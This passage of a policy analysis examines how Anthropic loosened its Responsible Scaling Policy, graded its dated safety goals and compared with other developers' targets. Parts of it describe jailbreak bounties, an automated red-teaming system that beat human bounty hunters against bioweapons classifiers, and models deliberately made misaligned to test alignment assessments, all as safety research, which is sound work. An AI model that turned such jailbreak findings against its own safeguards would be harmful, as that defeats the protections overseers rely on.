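Readers can use Anthropic's changelogs to check whether its changes mostly loosened the policy and whether they came shortly before the goals started to matter.

| Version | Main things loosened | Main things tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full tests instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on abilities and safeguards |
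| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of rivals | Regular risk reports; a public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | None clear | The trust can request outside review of risk reports |
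| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff must receive the full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts something |

Since version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has mainly added duties to plan, report or accept review, and has removed the promise that could have stopped training. The Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern at other developers.

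The timing is also suggestive. Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders in the same month that it declared the standard met. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking a biological weapon were more likely to get help by tricking a model than by stealing one. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that the possibility was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0. That may be a coincidence, because Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the rewrite for a year.

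Anthropic loosened some of its commitments after small failures to meet them. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it then extended the limit to six months. It argued that the shorter limit had led to rushed tests. This is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic extended the limit for that reason or because it was hard to meet.

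### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes maintaining the ASL-3 protections. Protecting models from the most capable state attackers falls mostly in the second group, which Anthropic says it can't commit to on its own. Anthropic calls the goals in its roadmap "public goals" and says they are not hard commitments.

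Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Are rivals close to a highly capable model? | Are their safeguards strong? | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| No | Doesn't matter | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
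| Yes | Yes, at all of them | To match their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| Yes | No, or nobody knows | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" one |

The situation in the last row looks most likely. Leading developers tend to be close together, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell which situation applies. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that without a policy.

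### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky helped METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He knows much more than outsiders about what the policy did inside the company, but he is defending a change he led.

He says the policy was mainly meant as a forcing function, something that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. The company would try hard to meet a published standard because falling short would be embarrassing. He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim.

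Karnofsky thinks the policy worked best against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Researchers gave priority to classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, largely because the policy demanded robust protection. Teams with other priorities had to build the classifiers into products, keep them fast and cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide whom to exempt. A public goal backed by the leadership helped get these teams to cooperate. He believes Anthropic's models would not have become as hard to jailbreak without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

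He says the effect on security was mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work and worked hard to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. He worries that it neglected many small, dull improvements as a result. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required that even a skilled employee with authorised access be unable to steal a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without the new limits.

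The policy stopped creating urgency at the next level, which people understood to mean protection from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be the same. Staff could try solutions that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

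He also reports enormous pressure to judge that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, because any other answer could have required a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

To see how this pressure could work, suppose that Alder, the invented developer, promises to stop training if its model can do a junior researcher's job. It asks ten senior staff whether the model can, and four say yes. Alder would probably write an extra report if that was all the answer required, but if the answer meant a year without a new model, someone would suggest asking again with a stricter definition of the job.

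Karnofsky's admission of this pressure is more credible than his praise for the policy because it doesn't flatter his employer, though it does help his case for removing the pause. The weakness in his claim about jailbreaks is that Anthropic might have built similar classifiers anyway to protect its reputation.

### A target and a stopping rule

Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He says he would run a faster five kilometres by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. Goal-setting theory predicts nearly the same thing, and the students with stretch goals in the airline simulation lost commitment.

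He reached this view by watching one company, so the agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence. The two goals he compares also differed in clarity as well as difficulty. Staff could test whether a jailbreak worked, whereas Anthropic had barely defined the ASL-4 standard. That vagueness could also have reduced the urgency.

Goal-setting theory also supports only half of the change. The old policy combined a target, to build certain safeguards, with a stopping rule, not to train more capable models without them. Research on hard goals measures how much people achieve when they try, so it offers no guidance on what a company should do if its best effort isn't enough.

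Suppose a model needs security of 10 on some scale, and Alder could reach 6 this year. Alder may get to 6 if it sets a target of 7, but only to 4 if it sets a target of 10 and staff become discouraged. The target of 7 is better, but 6 is still too low for the model, so Alder needs some other reason to train it.

Karnofsky gives two reasons against Anthropic pausing alone. He thinks less careful companies would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also expects a long period in which a developer can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a lone pause on such evidence would look like a false alarm.

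### Did Anthropic break its word?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitment. Some of them now regard every AI developer's safety promises as worthless. Mowshowitz himself writes that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. If even Anthropic can't make that commitment, its competitors seem unlikely to make it.

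In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy through the procedure it had announced, and there is no public sign that it failed to make a pause the old version required. Whether it broke its word depends on what readers were entitled to believe. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quotes an earlier description of such policies, under which a developer would delay "if needed" to get safeguards in place, and says it would be odd if this carried the unstated condition "unless others don't". An earlier commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* had argued that the policy never strictly required a pause, and that its presentation had misled people who work on AI safety.

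Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. The company also benefits from its reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. Anyone who joined or trusted the company because they expected it to pause has a fair complaint, even if Anthropic breached no clause of its policy.

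Other criticism has little to do with the policy's wording. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can improve itself. That objection could apply even to a company that fully complied with any version of the policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with good decisions that required large sacrifices, but finds others deeply disappointing and argues that the best available developer may still not be good enough.

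### The threshold arrives

Nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic reached roughly the point that its old promise was written for. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet its threshold for automated AI research and might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news digest. A week later it declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the declaration on what the company expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had judged that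 its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, and Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

The nearest threshold in version 2.2 was two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic estimated that normal progress multiplied effective training compute, a measure that counts both computing power and better methods, by about 35 a year. Two years of it would be

35 × 35 = 1,225

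or roughly a thousandfold. Meeting that threshold would have required at least ASL-4 security. The two definitions differ, so we can't be sure that Anthropic would have crossed the old one. If it had, it would have had to build that security, stop training models at that level, or invoke the footnote about rivals. Under the current policy it has to do none of these.

Yet Anthropic did slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model slipped to January and that over 100 staff moved to safety work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training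 a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. This wait could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The delay is evidence against the expectation, which Mowshowitz had reported in response to version 3.0, that Anthropic would do nothing that much interfered with its business plans. Only Anthropic knows when training would otherwise have begun, so it is unclear how strong this evidence is. Unlike a kept promise, the delay wasn't something that anyone outside the company could have relied on beforehand. Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

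### Why did the promise go?

One explanation is that the goal was too hard. Any company can stop training a model, but the safeguards that would have made a pause unnecessary may have been out of reach. In May 2025 Anthropic still called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although Karnofsky says he doubted from the start that security against states was achievable if powerful AI arrived soon. Anthropic kept the protections it had already built and made the harder ones conditional, as this explanation predicts. But existing protections also cost the least to keep, so Anthropic might have made the same choice even if the harder ones were achievable.

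Anthropic attributes the change to competition. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same argument to Time. The new conditions fit this explanation, since they all refer to competitors. However, Anthropic also says the situation it describes had not yet arisen, and the old footnote already allowed it to lower its safeguards if it did. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic acted so early. Karnofsky explains the timing by arguing that the old rules were distorting work every day, and that dropping them at the last moment would have taught other companies to scrap promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

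Anthropic may have feared that competition would put careless developers in the lead, or that it would lose customers and investors to competitors, and either fear would have led to the same text.

The November delay was short, so it doesn't rule out competition as the cause. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead, while a two-year pause would leave it 21 months behind.

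A third possible explanation, that consistency pressure was weak because everyone knew the policy could change, fits Anthropic's eight revisions in less than three years but not Karnofsky's account of the biggest one. He describes a long struggle with people who treated the policy as sacred. Staff would also have had little reason to feel pressure to judge models harmless if they had felt free to ignore the promise. They apparently did feel bound by it, but some of the pressure to be consistent affected the judgement of whether a model was dangerous, which was easier to change than the model's security.

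The most likely explanation combines the first two. Once the safeguards looked unattainable, Anthropic could keep its promise only by stopping development, which would have put it at a disadvantage to competitors. Because it had reserved the right to revise the policy, it could withdraw the promise without formally breaking it.

Internal estimates from 2025 would help to show how much difficulty and competition each mattered. If Anthropic thought the safeguards would take years even with unlimited money, difficulty mattered a lot. If it thought it could build them in six months but would fall behind its competitors, competition mattered more.

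Anthropic's behaviour under a law that bound all its competitors would also help show whether competition or difficulty was the main obstacle. If it was competition, Anthropic should then accept the safeguards it once promised, and if it was difficulty, it should ask for easier ones. Amodei's call for legal limits on the pace of AI development fits the competition explanation, but the call requires little of Anthropic until such a law passes.

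Finding out how much the right to revise mattered would require comparing Anthropic with a developer that faced the same rivals and risks but couldn't rewrite its promise. The other leading developers that weakened their pledges don't provide that comparison, because they too could rewrite their frameworks.

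## What happened when AI developers set themselves dated targets?

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, which it no longer thought it could keep alone, with a list of dated safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals cover security, safeguards against misuse, policy, and alignment, which here means preventing models from causing harm of their own accord. Anthropic (2026) logs each change to the list, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording of goals the company has finished or altered, so outsiders can compare what it planned with what it says it did. However, Anthropic both sets the goals and grades its own progress.

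Anthropic hopes the list will create pressure to get work done, especially work that needs many departments to cooperate. It aims to make the goals ambitious but achievable, and says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them.

### Twelve goals

Between February and October 2026, Anthropic set twelve goals with target dates, counting its two experimental security projects separately. It has closed seven of them. Two of these involve red-teaming, which means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses, and Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave.

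| Closed goal | First target date (2026 unless stated) | Stated confidence | Test of success | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security projects | 1 April | High | Choose and begin one to three projects, with further goals for each | None | Achieved by 2 April |
| Review data retention | 1 April | High | Finish an internal report, then set a new goal within six weeks or announce that there won't be one | None | Report finished 29 March, no new goal |
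| Plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May | Not given | List the components needed and estimate costs and timelines | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype of provable inference | 30 September | Not given | Have a prototype | Renamed on completion | Achieved by 30 September |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July | Not given | Share ambitious policy proposals | None | Anthropic judged it met on 8 July |
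| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October | High for some parts, moderate for others | Several checks on training and models | One rule loosened in July | Retired 19 October with parts undone |
| Build world-class red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Report on whether its own findings match or beat those of outsiders | None | Achieved 6 October |

The other five goals are still open.

| Open goal | Target date | What Anthropic aims to have | Changes |
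|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | A published proposal | None |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | A system that investigates misuse with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some products | None |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | None |
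| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | A published proposal, or an explanation of why there isn't one | None |
| Better security across the board | 1 July 2027 | A strong majority of a list of improvements | Two areas added in October |

The three oldest open goals still have the dates that Mowshowitz listed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* soon after the policy came out.

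Anthropic's success rate depends on how strictly one grades it. Six of the seven closed goals (86%) count as successes if one accepts a week's delay, a new deadline and the word "broadly". Only three clearly count (43%) if Anthropic had to finish everything by the original date: the data retention report, the provable inference prototype and the red-teaming system. Anthropic logged the launch of its security projects a day after the target and the policy proposals a week after theirs, but it may have finished the work earlier.

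Anthropic's statements of confidence will become more useful as they accumulate, because outsiders can check whether it reaches its "high confidence" goals more often than the others. So far it has met both goals in which it had high confidence throughout, but these were to write a report and to start some projects. Goal-setting theory predicts that such easy goals do little to raise effort. Of the two goals in which it had at least some moderate confidence, it met one early and retired the other.

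### Beating the bounty hunters

Anthropic's clearest success was on a goal that involved comparing its work with other people's. Its bug bounty pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and hundreds of people have taken part. In February it set a goal to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would match or beat their collective results. It finished on 6 October, 87 days early.

The comparison was between Anthropic's automated system and the best human entries in bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September against the company's biological weapons classifiers. Eight bounty questions and three generations of classifier made 24 contests. Anthropic reports that the system won 23 and tied one. The system took one to two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

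This result is hard to explain by luck. The contests aren't independent, since a trick that beats one generation of classifier may well beat the next. But if we count only the eight questions, and each side was equally likely to come out ahead on any of them, the system would win all eight only one time in 256 (2^8).

The goal was less precise than the final score suggests. In February Anthropic promised a report on whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders', without saying how it would count them. Comparing the best entries is reasonable but ignores variety. If the outsiders found ten different jailbreaks and the system found one that worked slightly better, the system would win, even though Anthropic could learn more from the outsiders. The February goal also covered chemical weapons, which Anthropic's summary of the comparison doesn't mention. Anthropic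 plans to publish a fuller account.

It is also unclear how much the goal contributed. An automated attacker probably gets better as the underlying models do, and those improved quickly in 2026, so Anthropic might have built an equally good system without announcing the goal. The result also doesn't show that the classifiers became harder to beat.

### A deadline that moved

In April Anthropic chose two long-shot security projects. One was to work out how the company could operate under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls, and how much this would slow its staff down. The first phase, a list of components and a rough estimate of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May.

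On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It said it wanted to use the resources for its long list of smaller security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. (The roadmap that Anthropic (2026) published that day gave the new date as 15 September in one place and 30 September in another. The company corrected the mistake in July.)

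Research on self-set goals predicts this kind of loosening just before a deadline, but there are reasons to judge it mildly. Anthropic said it was moving the resources to another safety goal, not to a product. Karnofsky had worried that the old policy led Anthropic to neglect small, dull security improvements, and this decision gave them priority. The new date was also within the six months Anthropic had originally allowed for such projects to produce useful answers.

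A scorecard that recorded only the missed date in May would have left out most of what happened. In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had made the list and gone beyond the first phase by building test environments to measure lost productivity. It had given other work priority over physical security. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, a big change from its doubts in May.

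The other project was a prototype of provable inference, a way to check that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. This would make it harder for attackers to alter a model secretly after training. Anthropic says its prototype runs on live systems. While building it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which has already caught one rare, harmless fault.

In April, Anthropic promised a technique for "provably" signing outputs. It now calls this work "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to get high assurance and that "provable inference" suggests too narrow an approach. The change may be sensible engineering, but under the new name a prototype that falls short of proof could count as a success, and only a specialist could tell the difference. Anthropic's team page, *Frontier Red Team*, links to a post called "Progress on provable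 inference for large language models", which gives specialists at least something to examine.

### The retired alignment goal

The goal of upholding Claude's Constitution had several parts and a target date of 1 October. Anthropic retired it 18 days after that date.

| What Anthropic planned in February | What it reported in October |
|---|---|
| Update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates | It is up to date, under a rule that Anthropic reworded in July |
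| Check a representative sample of training data for conflicts with the Constitution | Did this at first, then stopped doing it routinely |
| Assess the alignment of significantly more capable models | Done for all assessed models, with the Constitution as a core measure |
| Use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to learn more than behaviour alone shows | Evidence from interpretability appears in all recent system cards, the reports published with new models |
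| Thoroughly attack its own arguments that its models are aligned | Did this, but less extensively than it had intended |

Anthropic described the July change as a clarification, but the change can delay publication by months. Suppose Alder changes its constitution on 1 March and releases the first model trained on the new version on 1 June. If the 90 days start with the internal change, Alder must publish by 30 May. If they start with the release, it has until 30 August. The second rule is looser, though there is a case for it, since a document that hasn't shaped any model in use may still be a draft.

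Anthropic stopped the routine checks on training data because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later check of another sample also found nothing. Either the data contained no serious conflicts or the check couldn't detect them. Anthropic could find out which by secretly adding 100 examples that clearly violate the Constitution and counting how many the check catches. If it caught 95, its clean results would be reassuring and there would be a good argument for running it less often. Anthropic already tests its alignment assessments in a similar way, by running them on models it has deliberately made misaligned.

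The report on interpretability shows how a company can replace a hard standard with an easier one. Anthropic had aimed for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". In October it reported that all recent system cards featured evidence from interpretability. A system card could include pages of such evidence and still give readers no information beyond what behavioral tests provide. The evidence may have met the original standard, but Anthropic's summary doesn't establish that.

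Anthropic labelled the goal "retired" rather than achieved or missed. Its policy requires its Risk Reports to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals it failed to meet. The reports are due every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by about February 2027. That report will show whether Anthropic counts the goal as a failure.

Even so, Anthropic was much more open than the companies that let their 2020 climate targets vanish. It announced the retirement, admitted that its red-teaming had fallen short and left the original wording online. Without those disclosures, outsiders would have struggled to tell that anything was missing.

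Retiring the goal left alignment as the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a target date. Anthropic says it is reflecting on which goals work best for alignment, and has kept only the 90-day rule as a minimum. It had expected to meet most of the roadmap's goals by the time AI could automate the work of top research teams, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. When it declared in November that its threshold for automated AI research had been met, it had finished the red-teaming system and the policymaker roadmap, and had broadly finished the first stage of its security projects. But the "eyes on everything" and attack investigation goals were still open, and it had just retired the alignment goal.

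### Choosing not to set a goal

Some of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention" agreements, which keep sensitive information safe but make misuse harder to detect. In the summary of its February goal, Anthropic said it would study the problem and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". The full text also allowed Anthropic to announce that it wasn't setting a new goal, which it did on 5 May. As with the old pause promise, someone who read only the summary would have expected more than the full text required.

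Anthropic explained that it already had a major project on data retention under way, and that other internal processes would provide enough of a push. This suggests that the company sees less need for a public goal when a project already has strong internal support. In that case, a public date may add little except the risk of embarrassment. But a company that expected to be late would also want to avoid that risk, just as people in the walking programme made fewer commitments when friends would see them. Because Anthropic gave no date, outsiders can't tell whether the project is on schedule.

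The new goal on the pace of AI development has a similar opt-out. Anthropic can meet it by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to, so it is unlikely to miss the goal.

Anthropic has recorded twelve updates in the roadmap's log. Five mainly report that it achieved a goal, one corrects a date, and two add new goals. The other four loosened or ended something: the postponed security phase, the decision on data retention, the reworded 90-day rule and the retired alignment goal. Three of those four came within three weeks of a deadline. That timing fits Anthropic loosening goals it was about to miss, but a company would also naturally review its goals around their deadlines.

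Anthropic may also have publicized its successes slightly more than other outcomes. On 2 April it announced its first two achievements on the main page for its safety policy. The page's May updates include neither the postponement nor the decision on data retention, which appear in the roadmap's own log. This is only one instance, and the April announcement also covered changes to the policy.

### Did the work follow a goal gradient?

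If effort rises as a goal approaches, companies should often finish close to their deadlines. Anthropic closed five of its seven goals within about a week of the target date then in force. It finished the data retention report three days early, and logged the security launch a day late and the policy proposals a week late. It gave the target date, 30 September, as the completion date for both security projects.

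Procrastination could explain this as well as a goal gradient could, or a manager may have known how long the work would take and chosen the date accordingly. Anthropic also decides when a project is complete, so it may have called the security projects finished on 30 September because that was the date on the list.

Anthropic finished the red-teaming goal almost three months early, which doesn't fit the pattern. The comparison depended on bounties that ended on 11 September, so Anthropic could hardly have finished much sooner. The end of the bounties may have mattered more to the team than the January deadline.

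The decision to postpone the security phase conflicts with the simplest version of goal-gradient theory. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved resources to a goal almost 14 months away. A customer with nine stamps on a coffee card would be unlikely to start a new card at another café. But the team may have felt the usual urge to finish, while the managers above them may have compared the two projects and chosen the more distant one.

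The research also predicts that effort will fall after a company reaches a goal. Anthropic said it would set new goals whenever it achieved old ones, but it took 103 days to replace the policymaker roadmap, and on 19 October it removed the red-teaming goal without adding a direct successor. These gaps are weak evidence that effort fell, because its policy and red-teaming staff may have been just as busy without a public target.

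Seven closed goals from one company are too few to separate these explanations, and there is no comparison group. Anthropic presumably has safety projects with private deadlines, and knowing how often it meets those would help. That comparison would still be flawed, because Anthropic chooses which goals to publish and says it publishes goals where it expects a public date to help.

### Who checks the grades?

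When the roadmap came out, GovAI warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. The company's policy provides for a yearly outside review, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published updates on its goals without assessing whether the red-teaming system was any good.

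Anthropic sometimes lets outsiders comment on the substance of its safety claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they needed Anthropic's permission to publish it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their work. They expect better terms in future. A similar review of the roadmap could start with the 24 jailbreak contests. A reviewer would need the entries and the scoring rules.

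Anthropic's staff are probably the best-informed audience for the roadmap. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, and many must know whether "broadly achieved" is a fair description. But they work for the company being graded, so outsiders can't assume they would speak up if the grade were too generous.

Mowshowitz objects that the roadmap is a plan, not a set of commitments, and that Anthropic can change it at any time. The changes since February support that objection. Yet the roadmap gives outsiders more to examine than a conditional commitment does. Anthropic produced seven outcomes in eight months and described two of them in enough detail for outsiders to criticise.

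GovAI suggests that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. OpenAI tried something similar in 2023.

### Could outsiders have graded other targets?

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team for "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI much smarter than people under control. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years and dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort. It also said that a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety community. An outsider could have surveyed that community in July 2027 to test whether it was convinced, although people would have argued about whom to include.

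The 20% was harder to check, despite looking more precise, because OpenAI didn't publish its total computing power or a schedule for handing over the team's share. It could have given the team very little for three years and still said that the rest was coming. In May 2024, after ten months and before the deadline, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A promise of resources like the one GovAI proposes would therefore need a published amount for each quarter and someone outside the company who could confirm it.

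xAI set the target that was easiest to grade. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months, which meant by 10 May. It published the framework on 20 August, more than three months late. Anyone who could read a calendar could see that it had missed the date. The target said nothing about quality, however, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute's experts gave xAI's framework a D.

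Amodei's aim for interpretability was much more ambitious and harder to grade. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that Anthropic wanted to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. To grade this, an outsider would need to know how many problems a model has, including those that nobody has found. "By 2027" could also mean either the start of the year or the end.

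In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would put less effort into fully explaining neural networks and more into safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to have reached Amodei's aim yet, but it hasn't clearly abandoned it, because a tool could detect most problems without explaining everything else that happens inside a model.

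Anthropic could have made the aim checkable by having flaws planted in models. For example, it could have asked an outside group to hide one flaw in each of 50 models, and promised that its researchers would find at least 40 of them by 31 December 2027 using interpretability alone. It would then be clear to everyone whether Anthropic had met the target, although success on planted flaws wouldn't guarantee success on natural ones.

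In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern was a target for AI capability, not safety, and OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this target on schedule.

OpenAI's target had a precise date, but "intern" could mean a system that runs experiments designed by someone else or one that designs its own, and it could need help every hour or once a week. In August 2026, nobody outside OpenAI could have told from the word "intern" which result would count as a failure.

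OpenAI met a capability target on time and dropped a safety target after ten months. Two targets are too few to show that it takes capability targets more seriously than safety targets, and these two weren't equally hard. OpenAI could decide for itself what counted as an intern, but it had said that a solution to superalignment would have to convince other researchers.

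## What makes a public promise harder to drop?

OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team three years before its deadline, and Anthropic retired its alignment goal with parts unfinished. No outsider could have stopped either company. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied several ways to make goals and promises harder to abandon. Some help people act at the right time, while others add a penalty for failing to act.

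### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, names a situation and what the person will do in it. For example, someone whose goal is to eat more fruit might plan, "If I am packing my bag for work, I will put an apple in it." Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* and found that such plans had an effect of 0.65 on whether people reached their goals. According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, most of the comparison groups already had the goal, so the figure mainly measures what a plan adds to a goal. The usual explanation is that people with a plan notice the situation more readily and then act almost automatically, without having to decide again.

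Later estimates are mostly smaller. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* lists three earlier meta-analyses of planning and healthy eating, which found effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26. The last fell to 0.12 after correction for publication bias. However, all three meta-analyses included looser kinds of plan. Self-reports also seem to overstate the effect of plans. In health behaviour research cited by *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when participants reported their own behaviour, but from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively.

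If-then plans help people who want to do something but forget, hesitate or get distracted. A promise to pause if a model becomes dangerous has a similar form, but a company whose model crosses the threshold remembers its promise and has strong reasons to break it. The company also usually decides for itself whether the threshold has been crossed. Karnofsky described enormous pressure at Anthropic over that judgement.

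If-then plans are probably more useful for smaller decisions. Suppose Alder adopts this rule: "If a tester gets past the biology filter on ten requests in a row, the engineer on duty will switch the feature off within an hour." The engineer wouldn't have to work out what counts as severe or call an executive at midnight. Plans work better when people rehearse them, so Alder could hold drills. Gollwitzer and Sheeran also found that plans helped people give up on failing courses of action, which could keep a company from investing more in a filter that doesn't work.

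### Interim deadlines

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published the best-known study of interim deadlines in 2002. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, people proofread three passages, earning ten cents for each error they found and losing a dollar for each day they were late. Some had weekly deadlines, some had a single deadline at the end, and some chose their own. Those with weekly deadlines found the most errors and earned the most, and those with only a final deadline did worst. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate and will set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, but don't set them as well as someone else could.

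Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* but did not reproduce the result. Deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. In other experiments, many students chose binding deadlines when they could, but deadlines did not make people more likely to finish.

So there is little reason to think that a company will do more safety work just because its roadmap has more dates. Interim deadlines still help outsiders, who may learn in April instead of December that the work is late.

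### Money at stake

The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a stronger device in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). They offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account that required a urine test for nicotine after six months. Smokers who passed got their money back, and the rest lost it to charity.

Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. Even so, smokers who got the offer were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the difference persisted in a surprise test a year after the start. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, their chance of passing must have risen by about

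3 / 0.11 = 27 percentage points

That is a large effect for a smoking programme, but nearly nine in ten smokers turned down the contract. The people who would benefit most from a penalty may be the least willing to risk one, much as publicity put some people off in the walking programme.

An AI developer could make a similar contract by depositing money with a third party and agreeing to forfeit it if an outside tester found that the developer had broken a promise. The deposit would have to be much larger than a smoker's, because the risk of losing a million dollars wouldn't delay the release of a model expected to earn billions.

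### Audiences that punish

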